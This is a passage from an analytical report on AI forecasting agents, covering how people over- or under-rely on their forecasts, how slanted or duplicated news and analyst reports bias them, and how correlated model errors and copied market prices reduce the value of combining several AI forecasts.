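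An exact figure can still suggest more certainty than the agent has. If an agent's forecast varies by four points between repeated runs, users can learn very little from the difference between 72% and 70%. People may trust "72%" more than "about 70%" because it looks like a measurement. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied vaguer advice, in which an AI judged someone "more likely" to be over or under 21. It concluded that people may not treat such advice as evidence of a known strength, and left calibrated probabilities to future experiments.

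*Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* found that whether people revised their forecasts depended mainly on how far the advice was from their own view and how confident the adviser was compared with them. A statistical correction that moves an agent's forecast from 80% to 92% might therefore make it more persuasive without adding any evidence.

### Rejecting and ignoring good forecasts

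Before chatbots became common, research on forecasting advice often focused on the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) defines this as the tendency to distrust or reject an algorithm's advice even when it has proved better than human judgment. In the best-known version, which Dietvorst and colleagues described in 2015, the aversion occurs after people see the algorithm make a mistake.

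Even a perfectly calibrated agent will often seem wrong. If it gives ten independent events a 10% chance each, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will happen. A user may remember that event as a failure, even though about one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen. One such surprise justifies slightly less trust, because it is more likely with a bad agent than with a good one, but it doesn't justify ignoring the agent.

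Experts are particularly likely to prefer their own judgment. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people generally relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The experiments predate chatbots that can answer an expert's objections, so professionals may respond differently now.

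People also fail to use good advice from other sources. Himmelstein (2022), in *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*, offered people forecasts that combined a crowd's judgments but were labeled as coming from human experts, algorithms or both. Participants revised their own forecasts only about half the time, although the advice would have improved their accuracy on average. The label made no difference, so some of what looks like algorithm aversion may be a general reluctance to change one's mind.

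A forecast can also fail to change people's views because it challenges their expectations. ScienceBlog reports a March 2024 survey in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed some of 2,440 American adults forecasts that human-level AI could arrive as early as 2026. Respondents accepted that automation might come a little sooner, but most did not change their views on when it would affect them or what the government should do. The forecasts were about AI, not made by it, so the survey is only indirect evidence of how people treat an AI agent's forecasts.

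AI can influence people even when they disagree with it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) let people talk freely with politically slanted chatbots. The conversations moved users' opinions and decisions towards the chatbot's side, even when that side opposed their own party. A conversation may persuade people when a short written forecast does not, because the chatbot can respond to each objection.

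Ignoring a surprising forecast can also be reasonable. When Claude contradicted a nearly certain Kalshi price, it was usually less accurate than the market, so a user who based their estimate on that price would have been right to give Claude's forecast little weight.

Evidence on how people respond to seeing mistakes is mixed. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (Harvey and De Baets, 2025) notes that people predicting an outcome from a set of clues tend to prefer algorithms until they receive feedback on outcomes, and human judgment afterwards. Studies of forecasts that extend a series of past values found the reverse. This may be because some researchers asked people which source they preferred, while others measured how they used the advice.

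*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that AI predictions continued to influence people even after failing repeatedly. The experiment used a version of Newcomb's paradox, in which a person chooses whether to give up a guaranteed reward after an AI has predicted their choice. Some of the 1,305 participants gave up the reward because they believed in the AI's ability to predict. But the AI was predicting people's own behaviour, and they may find such predictions harder to dismiss than a wrong forecast of inflation.

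The trust people report is a poor guide to what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding how to give. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but those who talked to it did not donate differently from those who talked to a human or received no advice. A survey that finds high trust in AI forecasts would therefore not establish that people over-rely on them.

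### When is each mistake more likely?

Over-reliance seems most likely when the user has no estimate of their own, the agent gives fluent reasons, and the outcome will come too late to reveal a mistake. All three are often true of long-range and conditional forecasts. In an unfamiliar crisis, the outcome may come sooner, but the decision-maker usually has to act before it does.

Under-reliance is more likely when an experienced person already has a forecast, has recently seen the agent get a forecast wrong, or must make an effort to consult it. This may describe traders and professional analysts who handle many short-range questions. The best agents have their strongest record on such questions, so ignoring the agents can lead to avoidable errors.

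Always giving an agent's forecasts the same weight can lead a person to rely on it too little for some questions and too much for others. Suppose the person's error variance is 0.04 on every question, while the agent's is 0.02 on routine questions and 0.12 in crises. The best weight on the agent is 67% for routine questions and 25% in crises. Someone who always gives it half the weight relies on it too little on routine questions, though their final variance of 0.015 is close to the best possible 0.013. In crises they rely on it too much, and their final variance is 0.04, the same as if they hadn't consulted the agent.

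## How do biases in news and analyst reports get into a forecast?

A forecast can be biased because the sources are slanted, because the agent selected an unrepresentative part of them, or because the model learned a slant in training. The remedy depends on which of these happened. Searching again can help if the agent missed the local press, but not if all the available reports lean the same way.

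An agent can pass on a bias in its sources, partly correct it, or amplify it. Comparing its forecast with that of a careful reader who trusts the same sources and counts each piece of evidence once shows which it has done. Suppose the true chance of an event is 10%, and slanted coverage would lead this reader to 18%. An agent that also answers 18% has passed the bias on, one that answers 14% has partly corrected it, and one that answers 25% has amplified it. Most studies measure only whether slanted sources move the forecast, which is enough to show that an agent passes on bias but not that it amplifies it.

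### What gets reported

Journalists write more about things that happen than about things that don't. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 threatened strikes went ahead, and that the press covered 90% of those but only 30% of the threats that didn't lead to a strike. The archives would then contain 135 threats that led to a strike and 255 that did not. An agent that takes its base rate from these reports would estimate the chance that a threatened strike goes ahead at 35% instead of 15%, even though every article is accurate.

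The absence of reports is also evidence, but its value depends on how well the press covers a place. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of a coup this year, and reporters would report warning signs 80% of the time if a coup was coming and 20% of the time if it wasn't. If they report nothing, the chance falls to about 3%. In a country where reporters are only a tenth as likely to report warning signs in either case, silence leaves the chance above 9%. An agent that treats silence the same way everywhere will underestimate the risk in poorly covered countries.

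Differences in coverage between countries can affect a model's forecasts even before it searches for evidence. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to predict share prices and earnings six months ahead for nearly 5,000 firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. ChatGPT was more optimistic, predicting share prices that were higher than DeepSeek's by 12.5% of the average share price. Its errors were also 12% larger for prices and 68% larger for earnings.

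The models probably differed because ChatGPT had seen too little Chinese news. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave both models summaries of two years of Chinese-language reports on each firm. The models also agreed about American firms and about invented firms with Chinese-sounding names, so ChatGPT does not seem to have learned to be optimistic about China in general.

ChatGPT was too optimistic about firms whose bad news the US media had missed and relatively pessimistic about firms whose good news they had missed, so a user could not have corrected the bias by lowering every forecast. The bias persisted when Cao and colleagues changed the language of the prompt or the use of retrieval, so an ordinary search may not supply the missing news.

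Searching in more languages seems to improve forecasts a little. In Wang, Zhou and colleagues' *Beyond Inherent Cognition Biases in LLM-Based Event Forecasting* (2025), a small Llama model answered 70.9% of questions correctly with English-language news and YouTube transcripts, and 73.4% when the search also covered the official languages of the countries and organisations involved. A small Mistral model improved from 79.0% to 80.3%. Gains this small could be due to chance, but both are in the expected direction.

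### From search query to summary

The wording of a query affects which side of an argument the agent reads. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected web documents on 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions by searching for both answers, such as "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism". This produced an almost even split of 7,428 passages for yes and 7,630 for no. An agent that searches only for the event in its question might find more one-sided passages.

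But an even split can mislead too. The evidence that vaccines do not cause autism is overwhelming, so a reader who saw equal numbers of passages on each side would get the wrong impression. Searching for both answers makes the agent less likely to miss an argument, but it doesn't show how strong each argument is.

A query can also bring back pages about the wrong thing. Karkar and Chopra used the text of each forecasting question to search for news and gave the models ten snippets. One question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, a model correctly answered yes, because it assumed MATS was an academic programme that usually opens applications then. When given snippets that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, the model changed its answer to no. Karkar and Chopra call this definition drift.

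The relevance filter does not check reliability, and the model may not correct for this when it reads the articles. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes an earlier finding that when retrieved documents conflict, models rely mainly on how closely each one matches the query and largely ignore signs of credibility, such as who published it.

An agent can lose an important caveat when it summarizes its sources, as in the Nigerian strike forecast, but summarizing does not always do harm. When Cao and colleagues replaced the summaries of Chinese news with five full articles chosen at random, the results were very similar. The strike forecast depended on one sentence, whereas a share-price prediction probably depends on the general tone of the news.

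Bias can come from selecting passages or from interpreting them. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having twelve models read 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from large American companies. The study assigned each model an investor's role, such as short seller (someone who profits when a share price falls), but asked it to score the evidence neutrally from −1 to +1. The role should not have affected this score, yet the four roles in the main comparison moved it by 0.20 on average.

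In that version of the experiment, the role also affected which passages the model received. When Asaad and colleagues gave every role identical passages, 69% of the effect remained, and for the short seller typically 89% did. Most of the bias therefore came from how the models interpreted the evidence, so better search alone would not have removed it. The experiment used investor roles rather than slanted news, so the proportions may differ for a forecasting agent.

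### Counting the same report more than once

Suppose an event has a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. A news report then appears that is twice as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. The report doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. If four other websites copy the story, there is still only one piece of evidence. An agent that treats the five texts as independent will double the odds five times:

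| Texts treated as independent | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |

A careful reader would go no higher than 18%, so a forecast of 78% is amplification in the strict sense. This can happen even when the original report is not slanted.

Most news reports are neither exact copies nor fully independent. Five reporters at the same press conference share a source, but each may notice something different. If the errors of k reports have a correlation of ρ with one another, a standard formula puts their combined value at

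k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reports. With a correlation of 0.5, five reports are worth about 1.7, and the forecast in the example should be 26%. With a correlation of 0.2 they are worth 2.8, and it should be 43%. An agent that dismissed four of the five as copies would answer 18%, which is too low in both cases.

Experiments suggest that some models count repetition as additional evidence. The 2026 paper on retrieved documents cites a finding that verbatim repetition from one source swayed models as much as real agreement between several sources. Naphade gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers. Distinct documents changed the answer on 63–68% of questions, depending on the model, and paraphrases of a single document changed it on 70–77%. Since a paraphrase adds no new argument, this is good evidence that the models counted the same argument more than once.

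Distinct documents still had some advantage over paraphrases. When an answer changed, it took 1.3–1.5 distinct documents on average, compared with 1.7–2.2 paraphrases. The models were small or fairly old by late 2026 standards, and the questions were about disputed facts rather than future events. Naphade also found that the documents a model read first had more influence than those it read last, so the order of search results may affect a forecast.

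The strongest current models can handle dependent reports well if the prompt states how dependent they are. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) set up artificial problems in which two sources each issue three reports about a hidden fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly the reports from one source depended on one another, so each problem had an exact correct probability to compare with the model's answer.

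When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without further help. An instruction to count each source only once made their answers worse, with a typical error of 21 percentage points, because following it meant ignoring good evidence. When the three reports from a source were always identical, the same instruction improved the answers of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Without the instruction, Haiku's answers were off by at least 17 points, which suggests that it was counting copies as separate evidence.

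An agent reading real news is not told how far the articles depend on one another, so it has to work out where each piece of evidence originally came from. Shao and colleagues did not test this. Their results show that a good model can do the arithmetic, so the harder problem is probably finding out who copied whom.

### What happens when models get more news

Karkar and Chopra asked their 150 questions with and without the ten news snippets. The table gives the average share of correct yes-or-no answers across four models:

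| Topic | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |

Across all topics, accuracy went from 64% to 62%, so the news made little difference on average. With so few questions per topic, even the larger changes in individual topics could be due to chance. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, went from 94 correct answers to 99 and did not get worse in any topic. Newer models may be better at using news.

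Accurate news can lead to a wrong forecast. In one case, a model was asked whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, it answered no with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the obstacles to such a policy. After reading headlines from April and May that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%, it answered yes with 65% confidence. The tariffs did not rise that far in time. Karkar and Chopra call this error rumour overweighting.

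Another question was whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be above 6,050 on June 13. The model first answered no, because the index was struggling to pass 6,000 and few trading days were left. It switched to yes after reading about record highs and market analysts' raised forecasts ("strategist upgrades targeting 6100"), and was wrong. Karkar and Chopra attribute this to recency bias, the tendency to give recent news too much weight compared with longer trends.

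Karkar and Chopra do not report how often each kind of mistake occurred. A model that ignored every statement about the future would also make mistakes. Elon Musk's announcement of a date for Grok 4, for example, was a statement of intent, but traders were right to believe it. The agent has to judge whether the people behind a report control the outcome, and how often such reports come true.

*The Corroboration Illusion* offers clearer evidence that news can push forecasts in one direction. The study tested small models on 500 resolved questions, and only 15% of the events happened. In runs on ordinary news, the average forecast was 20% when the system kept no articles and 46% when it kept three to five.

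These two figures probably exaggerate the effect, because events that attract no coverage may also be less likely. In a fairer comparison, on the same 500 questions, the main model's average forecast without retrieval was 33%, already more than twice the true frequency. With retrieval it was 49%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, no better than answering 50% every time.

Almost all of this damage came from the general rise in the forecasts. The Brier score is the sum of the squared average error and the variance of the errors around that average. The squared average error rose from (0.33 − 0.15)² = 0.032 without retrieval to (0.49 − 0.15)² = 0.116 with it. This increase, 0.083 before rounding, accounts for about nine tenths of the damage.

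The articles still helped the model slightly in distinguishing more likely events from less likely ones, although they made nearly everything look more likely than it was. Given a random pair of events, one that happened and one that didn't, the chance that the model had assigned a higher probability to the one that happened rose from 70.7% to 72.2%.

The models may have passed on the articles' bias without amplifying it. If the press mostly covers events that seem likely to happen, a careful reader of the same articles might also have been too optimistic, but the study did not include such a reader for comparison. However, adding five articles written to be balanced raised the average forecast by a further 3–7 points, depending on the model. If those articles really were balanced, the models treated the evidence as more one-sided than it was. Articles planted to push a forecast in a chosen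 direction are a separate problem.

### Analysts' forecasts

Brokers' analysts publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell shares. They have commercial reasons to be optimistic, since their employers may also want investment-banking business from the companies they rate. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analyst reports and compared the ratings with how the shares later performed relative to others:

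| Rating | Analysts' reports | By later returns |
|---|---|---|
| Bullish | 72% | 30% |
| Neutral | 27% | 40% |
| Bearish | 0.3% | 30% |

The percentages in the last column follow from how Hu and Zhao defined the categories, so the gap between 72% and 30% does not measure optimism exactly. Even so, there were 6,410 bullish reports and only 26 bearish ones.

The ratings also contained almost no information about later returns. They were correct 33% of the time, about the same as if the same mix of ratings had been assigned at random. Always answering "neutral" would have been correct 40% of the time. An agent that takes a bullish rating as good news is therefore responding to something analysts say about most companies.

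Some of the optimism probably starts with the companies. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) used a language model to rewrite executives' presentations to investors, changing the emphasis but not the numbers. It estimates that analysts over-react to optimism and under-react to talk of risk and uncertainty. An agent that reads both the presentation and the analysts' reports may find the same optimism in both and treat the reports as confirmation.

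Analysts may also herd, or keep their forecasts close to one another's, because an analyst who is wrong along with everyone else has less to explain than one who is wrong alone. Herding makes a consensus look stronger than it is. By the formula for dependent reports, ten analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 give only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The 0.8 is an assumption, and the real correlation probably varies between markets. Consultants who sell market forecasts have similar incentives, but measurements of their bias are hard to find.

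*Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words* (Ke, 2025) found that the text of more than 1.1 million analyst reports strongly predicts the analysts' own forecast errors. The errors are therefore partly systematic, and a language model that had learned the pattern could, in principle, correct for them.

Hu and Zhao gave 19 models analyst reports and asked each model for its own rating. The models mostly repeated the analysts' ratings. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst about 95% of the time when the report stated the rating and 87% of the time when the researchers had removed it, so most of the slant was evidently in the rest of the text. When the researchers replaced the real rating with a false one, GPT-5 adopted the false rating in 34% of cases. This figure ranged from 11% to 60% across the models and did not depend strongly on their size.

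Removing the analyst's rating barely raised GPT-5's accuracy, from 33.0% to 33.6%. Removing every strongly opinionated sentence helped GPT-4 more, raising its accuracy from 33.9% to 35.9%, but this was still worse than answering "neutral" every time.

GPT-5 passed on the analysts' bias but can't have amplified it much. If it disagreed with them in only about 5% of cases, its share of bullish ratings can't have been much above 78%, compared with the analysts' 72%. But Hu and Zhao showed the models one report at a time. An agent that reads ten bullish reports on the same company could still amplify the bias by treating them as ten independent opinions.

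### Bias from training

Models can also be optimistic without any analysts' reports. According to Princeton's notes (2026) on a talk about AI and investing, language models are too optimistic about expected share returns and extrapolate strongly from past ones. Changing the prompt reduced the extrapolation only modestly. In Zhang's *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models all advised buying in at least 95% of their joint recommendations on large American stocks, but it is unclear whether this came from training or from what the models had read about the companies.

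Wang and colleagues tested models for political slants with 218 questions about six conflicts or rivalries, including those between the United States and China and between Ukraine and Russia. One question asked whether Syria would gain more freedom and democracy after the rebel group HTS overthrew the Assad government. Annotators recorded which side's view each possible answer matched. The models could decline to answer. The test does not measure accuracy, because many of the questions have no agreed answer.

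All six models more often gave the answer that matched the side the researchers grouped with the West. The gap ranged from 12 percentage points for the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B to 47 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's smaller gap suggests that training text contributes to the preference. Favoring one side's answers is not necessarily an error, since that side may be right more often.

The researchers then added background statements to the questions. Statements that favoured the side a model already preferred widened the gap by 2–16 points, while statements for the other side moved it 32–51 points the other way and sometimes reversed it. So one-sided sources can outweigh what these models learned in training.

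When the models received a statement from each side, their average slant fell from 34–47 points to 22–40. If the two statements were equally strong, the models' answers were still more one-sided than the evidence they received. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the tested models, wrote the statements, and their strength is uncertain. Even if they were equal, the models had the slant before they read anything, so they were adding their own bias rather than amplifying one in the sources. By contrast, ChatGPT's optimism about Chinese firms disappeared when it received the missing news, as one would expect if the cause was a gap in information.

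Asking a model which source influenced it most is unlikely to establish where a bias came from. Naphade had Llama-3.1-70B name the document whose removal would change its answer the most, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model was right on only 26% of questions, compared with about 11% expected from picking one of the nine or so documents at random.

### Search still improves forecasts on average

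Agents generally forecast better with news than without it, so one could object that these biases matter little. On ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, search improved the Brier score of Alur and colleagues' system from 0.116 to 0.085 when the system had no access to market prices. In Wang and colleagues' tests, retrieved information raised the small Llama model's accuracy from 60.9% to 73.4%.

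Much of the evidence of harm comes from small or older models given a fixed set of documents. Agents that choose their own searches seem to gain more. Alur and colleagues compared two search services on all 498 ForecastBench questions. Without search, the agent scored 0.1230 (lower is better). With a fixed list of queries, the worse service barely improved the score, to 0.1217, while the better service brought it to 0.1174. When the agent could decide what to look for next, the better service brought it to 0.1140. Turning off search to avoid biased news would therefore be a mistake for most questions about current events.

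Search can make forecasts more accurate on average and still introduce a bias that matters to the user. Suppose an agent without search is typically off by 20 percentage points in either direction. With search, its typical random error falls to 10 points, but its forecasts are also 8 points too high on average. The mean squared error falls from 0.04 to about 0.016, so the individual forecasts are much better.

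Suppose a ministry adds up the agent's forecasts for 50 risks to estimate how many emergencies it will face this year. Random errors largely cancel out in the total, but a shared bias accumulates. Without search, the estimate would typically be off by about 1.4 emergencies. With search, it would be about four too high, even though each forecast is more accurate.

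## Are several AI forecasts independent of each other and of the market?

AI forecasts tend to share many of their errors, and some mostly repeat a market price. Someone who consults three agents and a prediction market may therefore have only slightly more evidence than if they had consulted one. How much more is uncertain, because the most direct measurement of the overlap used 2024-era models without search and is probably too high.

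### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose three agents each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be right on 51.2% of questions and all three wrong on 0.8%, so a unanimous answer is right 98% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, every answer is unanimous and 80% are right, no better than one agent. A user who sees three matching answers on a question can't tell from the agreement which case applies.

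The same problem limits what a user gains by averaging probabilities. If each agent's errors have a variance of σ² and any two agents' errors have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent forecasters would need to number

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

for their average to be equally accurate. This is the effective number of forecasters, and it is the same formula that gives the value of overlapping news reports. The table assumes three forecasters who are each typically off by 15 percentage points:

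| Correlation between errors | Effective number | Typical error of the average (points) | Effective number if many more join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8.7 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 10.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 12.2 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 13.8 | 1.3 |

The last column is 1/r, the upper limit that the effective number approaches as models are added. At a correlation of 0.77, a hundred models would count as less than 1.3 independent ones.

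Shared errors also reduced the benefit of combining COVID-19 forecasts, which came from disease models rather than chatbots. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined 28 models whose combined forecast had a 34% lower error than a simple baseline. It calculates that the reduction would have been 97% if the models' errors had been independent and unbiased. That figure seems to come from dividing the error by 28. Average absolute error shrinks only with the square root of 28, which would give a reduction of about 84%, still far more than 34%. Many of the models belonged to a few families, and errors within a family often had correlations above 0.95.

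### Spiro's three studies

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models saw each question with its background description and had to reply with only a number. Their errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude and at about 0.75 for the other two pairs, with a mean of 0.77. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7–14 percentage points on average.

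By the formula, these three models are equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters. Spiro gives about 1.3, but that is the upper limit however many such models are added. For comparison, Spiro cites earlier research in which people's errors had correlations of 0.1–0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, three people are equivalent to 2.14 independent forecasters.

The real difference between models and people is probably smaller than it appears. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast is too low, so by this definition even forecasters whose mistakes are unrelated will have correlated errors. The models' Brier scores averaged 0.175, and the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084. If the crowd's forecasts had been the true probabilities, the models' differences from those probabilities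 would have had a correlation of only about 0.5, and the three models would count as about 1.5 independent forecasters. The crowd was surely imperfect, so the right correlation is probably between 0.5 and 0.77.

The models may also have learned some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence, and found a correlation of 0.78 on the other 414. The correlation hardly changed, which is reassuring, but this check would miss any answer that only one or two of the models had learned. The test also provides little evidence about current agents, which can search and reason before they answer.

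The second study looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts before the launch with its forecasts three months later. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models (a correlation of 0.20), but also towards the truth. After allowing for the movement towards the truth, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved 0.23 points towards the models for every ten points of difference between the crowd's and the models' forecasts (95% interval −0.27 to 0.73).

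This result is compatible with either no influence or a modest one. A study of this size would have only about a 23% chance of detecting a true effect as large as the estimate, and Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters are also more skilled than most people who consult a chatbot. The comparison used forecasts that Spiro collected in 2025, from models that nobody could have consulted in early 2023.

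In the third study, Spiro compared the average biases of the models and the crowd on five topics. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the correlation between the two was 0.87. In technology, for example, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. On later questions, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text, so consulting one may only confirm a person's own bias.

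The conclusion is plausible, but a correlation across five topics is weak evidence for it. Only eight technology questions came from the later period, and the change in the correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92). The similarity in the earlier period may also be partly an artefact. About three quarters of the questions came from that period, so if few of its technology events happened, both the crowd and the models would look too optimistic about technology.

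### Do agents that search share fewer errors?

Averaging forecasts helps only to the extent that they differ. The Brier score of the average forecast equals the average of the individual Brier scores minus the variance of the forecasts. Suppose two agents give an event 60% and 80%, and it happens. They score 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If both had said 70%, averaging would not have improved the score.

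In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic applied this idea to models with access to search results. They used 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus bot tournament. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts. Grok 4 and an open model that Mantic had trained for forecasting differed more from the rest.

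They then tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the five models, with at most three from any one. The best combination had two forecasts from Mantic's own model and one each from Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Grok was only the third most accurate model by itself, so it probably contributed so much because its mistakes differed from the other models'.

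These differences are small and have no confidence intervals, and the researchers chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it. They also measured how much the forecasts differed rather than how much the errors did, and two excellent forecasters will agree because both are right. All the models seem to have received the same search results, so the test does not show how much separate searches would help. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents with separate evidence made more substantive revisions than agents that shared it. No published study appears to have measured how correlated agents' errors are when they run their own searches on ordinary forecasting questions.

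The missing figure matters to anyone who compares forecasts from several agents. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group that monitors American democracy, lists forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch next to those of experts and the Metaculus crowd. If the three AI forecasts agree, readers can't tell whether the agents reached them independently. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because Mantic made its forecasts on June 16 and FutureSearch between July 7 and 27, when it had more news to draw on.

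The highest correlation was in daily share recommendations, where Zhang found that the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96, making the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Their majority recommendation was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an estimated 64.9% if their errors had been independent. The correlation was so high mostly because all three often said "buy" for the same share, and were then right or wrong together. The sample was also narrow, with 24 mostly technology stocks. Zhang cites broader evidence from a study of more than 300 language models, in which the larger and more accurate models had the most correlated errors, even when different companies had made them.

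### Forecasts that repeat the market

Agents can also share an error because they read the same market price. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within about 0.5 percentage points of the price. This was enough to make it the most accurate language model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones. It could have done better by looking up the current price, since the one in the prompt was usually ten days old. If the market price is 30% and a model like this also forecasts 30%, the user does not have a second, independent forecast.

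The *Financial Times* test on forecasting Federal Reserve decisions, published in July 2026, is more realistic because the system did its own research. The system only matched the market, and its explanations suggest why. According to Good Judgment, the system wrote in its rationale for the April 2026 meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it started from Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which derives probabilities from futures prices. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

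These explanations may not show what produced the forecasts, but a system that starts from market prices will usually end up near them. It will also start with the market's errors, which some people can avoid. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier *Financial Times* analysis in which superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025.

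### Do agents know anything the market doesn't?

In August 2026, Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price and found 442 significantly less accurate. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus could not show that any entry was better. One of the top 30 entries had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price, though Dominus warns that resemblance does not prove copying.

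The count of 442 is weak evidence about the best agents, because the entries include many old and basic models. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the entries. ForecastBench scores them against the market price on the day forecasts are due, but the price it gives them is ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 instead of 0.077. An entry could therefore beat the price it was given and still count as worse than the market. In Dominus's other comparison, which allows for this, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than copying the older price would have.

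The case for Cassi's system is stronger. Its Brier score beat the market's by 0.022, with a 95% interval of 0.006 to 0.040. Dominus considers it fair to test Cassi without the correction because the Forecasting Research Institute had already singled it out. But the Institute did so because Cassi had scored well on much the same data, so luck may still explain part of its lead. Cassi probably adds something to the market price, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

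Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) tests whether a model's forecast improves a prediction that already uses the market price. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds and 370,972 forecasts, the improvement was close to zero, and newer models did no better than older ones. If the price gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, adding a model's forecast would typically raise this to 70.1%, while adding a superforecaster's would raise it to about 77%.

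The human figure comes from one round in 2024. On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters' advantage over the models was barely statistically significant. The models were mostly standard ones without the tools of a full agent. Agents from outside teams did slightly better, but that difference nearly disappeared when the best round was excluded. Vaticinus, which builds forecasting systems itself, hypothesizes that new information comes from research rather than from larger models.

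The AIA Forecaster gives some evidence that an AI forecast can be independent of the market. Alur and colleagues blocked their agent from the main prediction-market sites and tested it on 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111 (lower is better). A combination with about one third of the weight on the agent and two thirds on the market scored 0.106, better than either alone. Applied to these scores, a weighted version of the rule for averages implies that the agent and the market typically differed by about 20 percentage points, so the agent was clearly not copying the market.

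This was a backtest, and leaked information from after the cutoff would also look like something the market had missed. Leakage probably explains little of the gain, since removing every suspicious search result barely changed the agent's score on ForecastBench. A larger concern is that the 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each with five forecast dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would. The best weighting of the agent's forecast and the market price also depends on the questions. On 76 easier ForecastBench questions, the agent scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, and adding the market price to the agent's forecast did not help.

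An agent can thus be less accurate than the market and still be worth consulting, provided it did not start from the market price. Giving it the price usually improves its forecast. In Alur and colleagues' test, the score on those 76 questions improved from 0.085 to 0.075. But a user who already has the price then learns less when the agent's forecast agrees with it, and may count the market price twice.

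### When agents trade on prices that other agents moved

Agents can also influence one another through the market without direct contact. Suppose that a contract costs 25 cents, which implies odds of 1 to 3, and that a news report should double the odds. An agent reads the report, calculates odds of 2 to 3, and buys until the price reaches 40 cents. A second agent takes 40% as its starting point, reads the same report and doubles the odds again, to 4 to 3, even though the price already reflects the report. It buys until the price is 57 cents. A third agent repeats the mistake and pushes the price to 73 cents.

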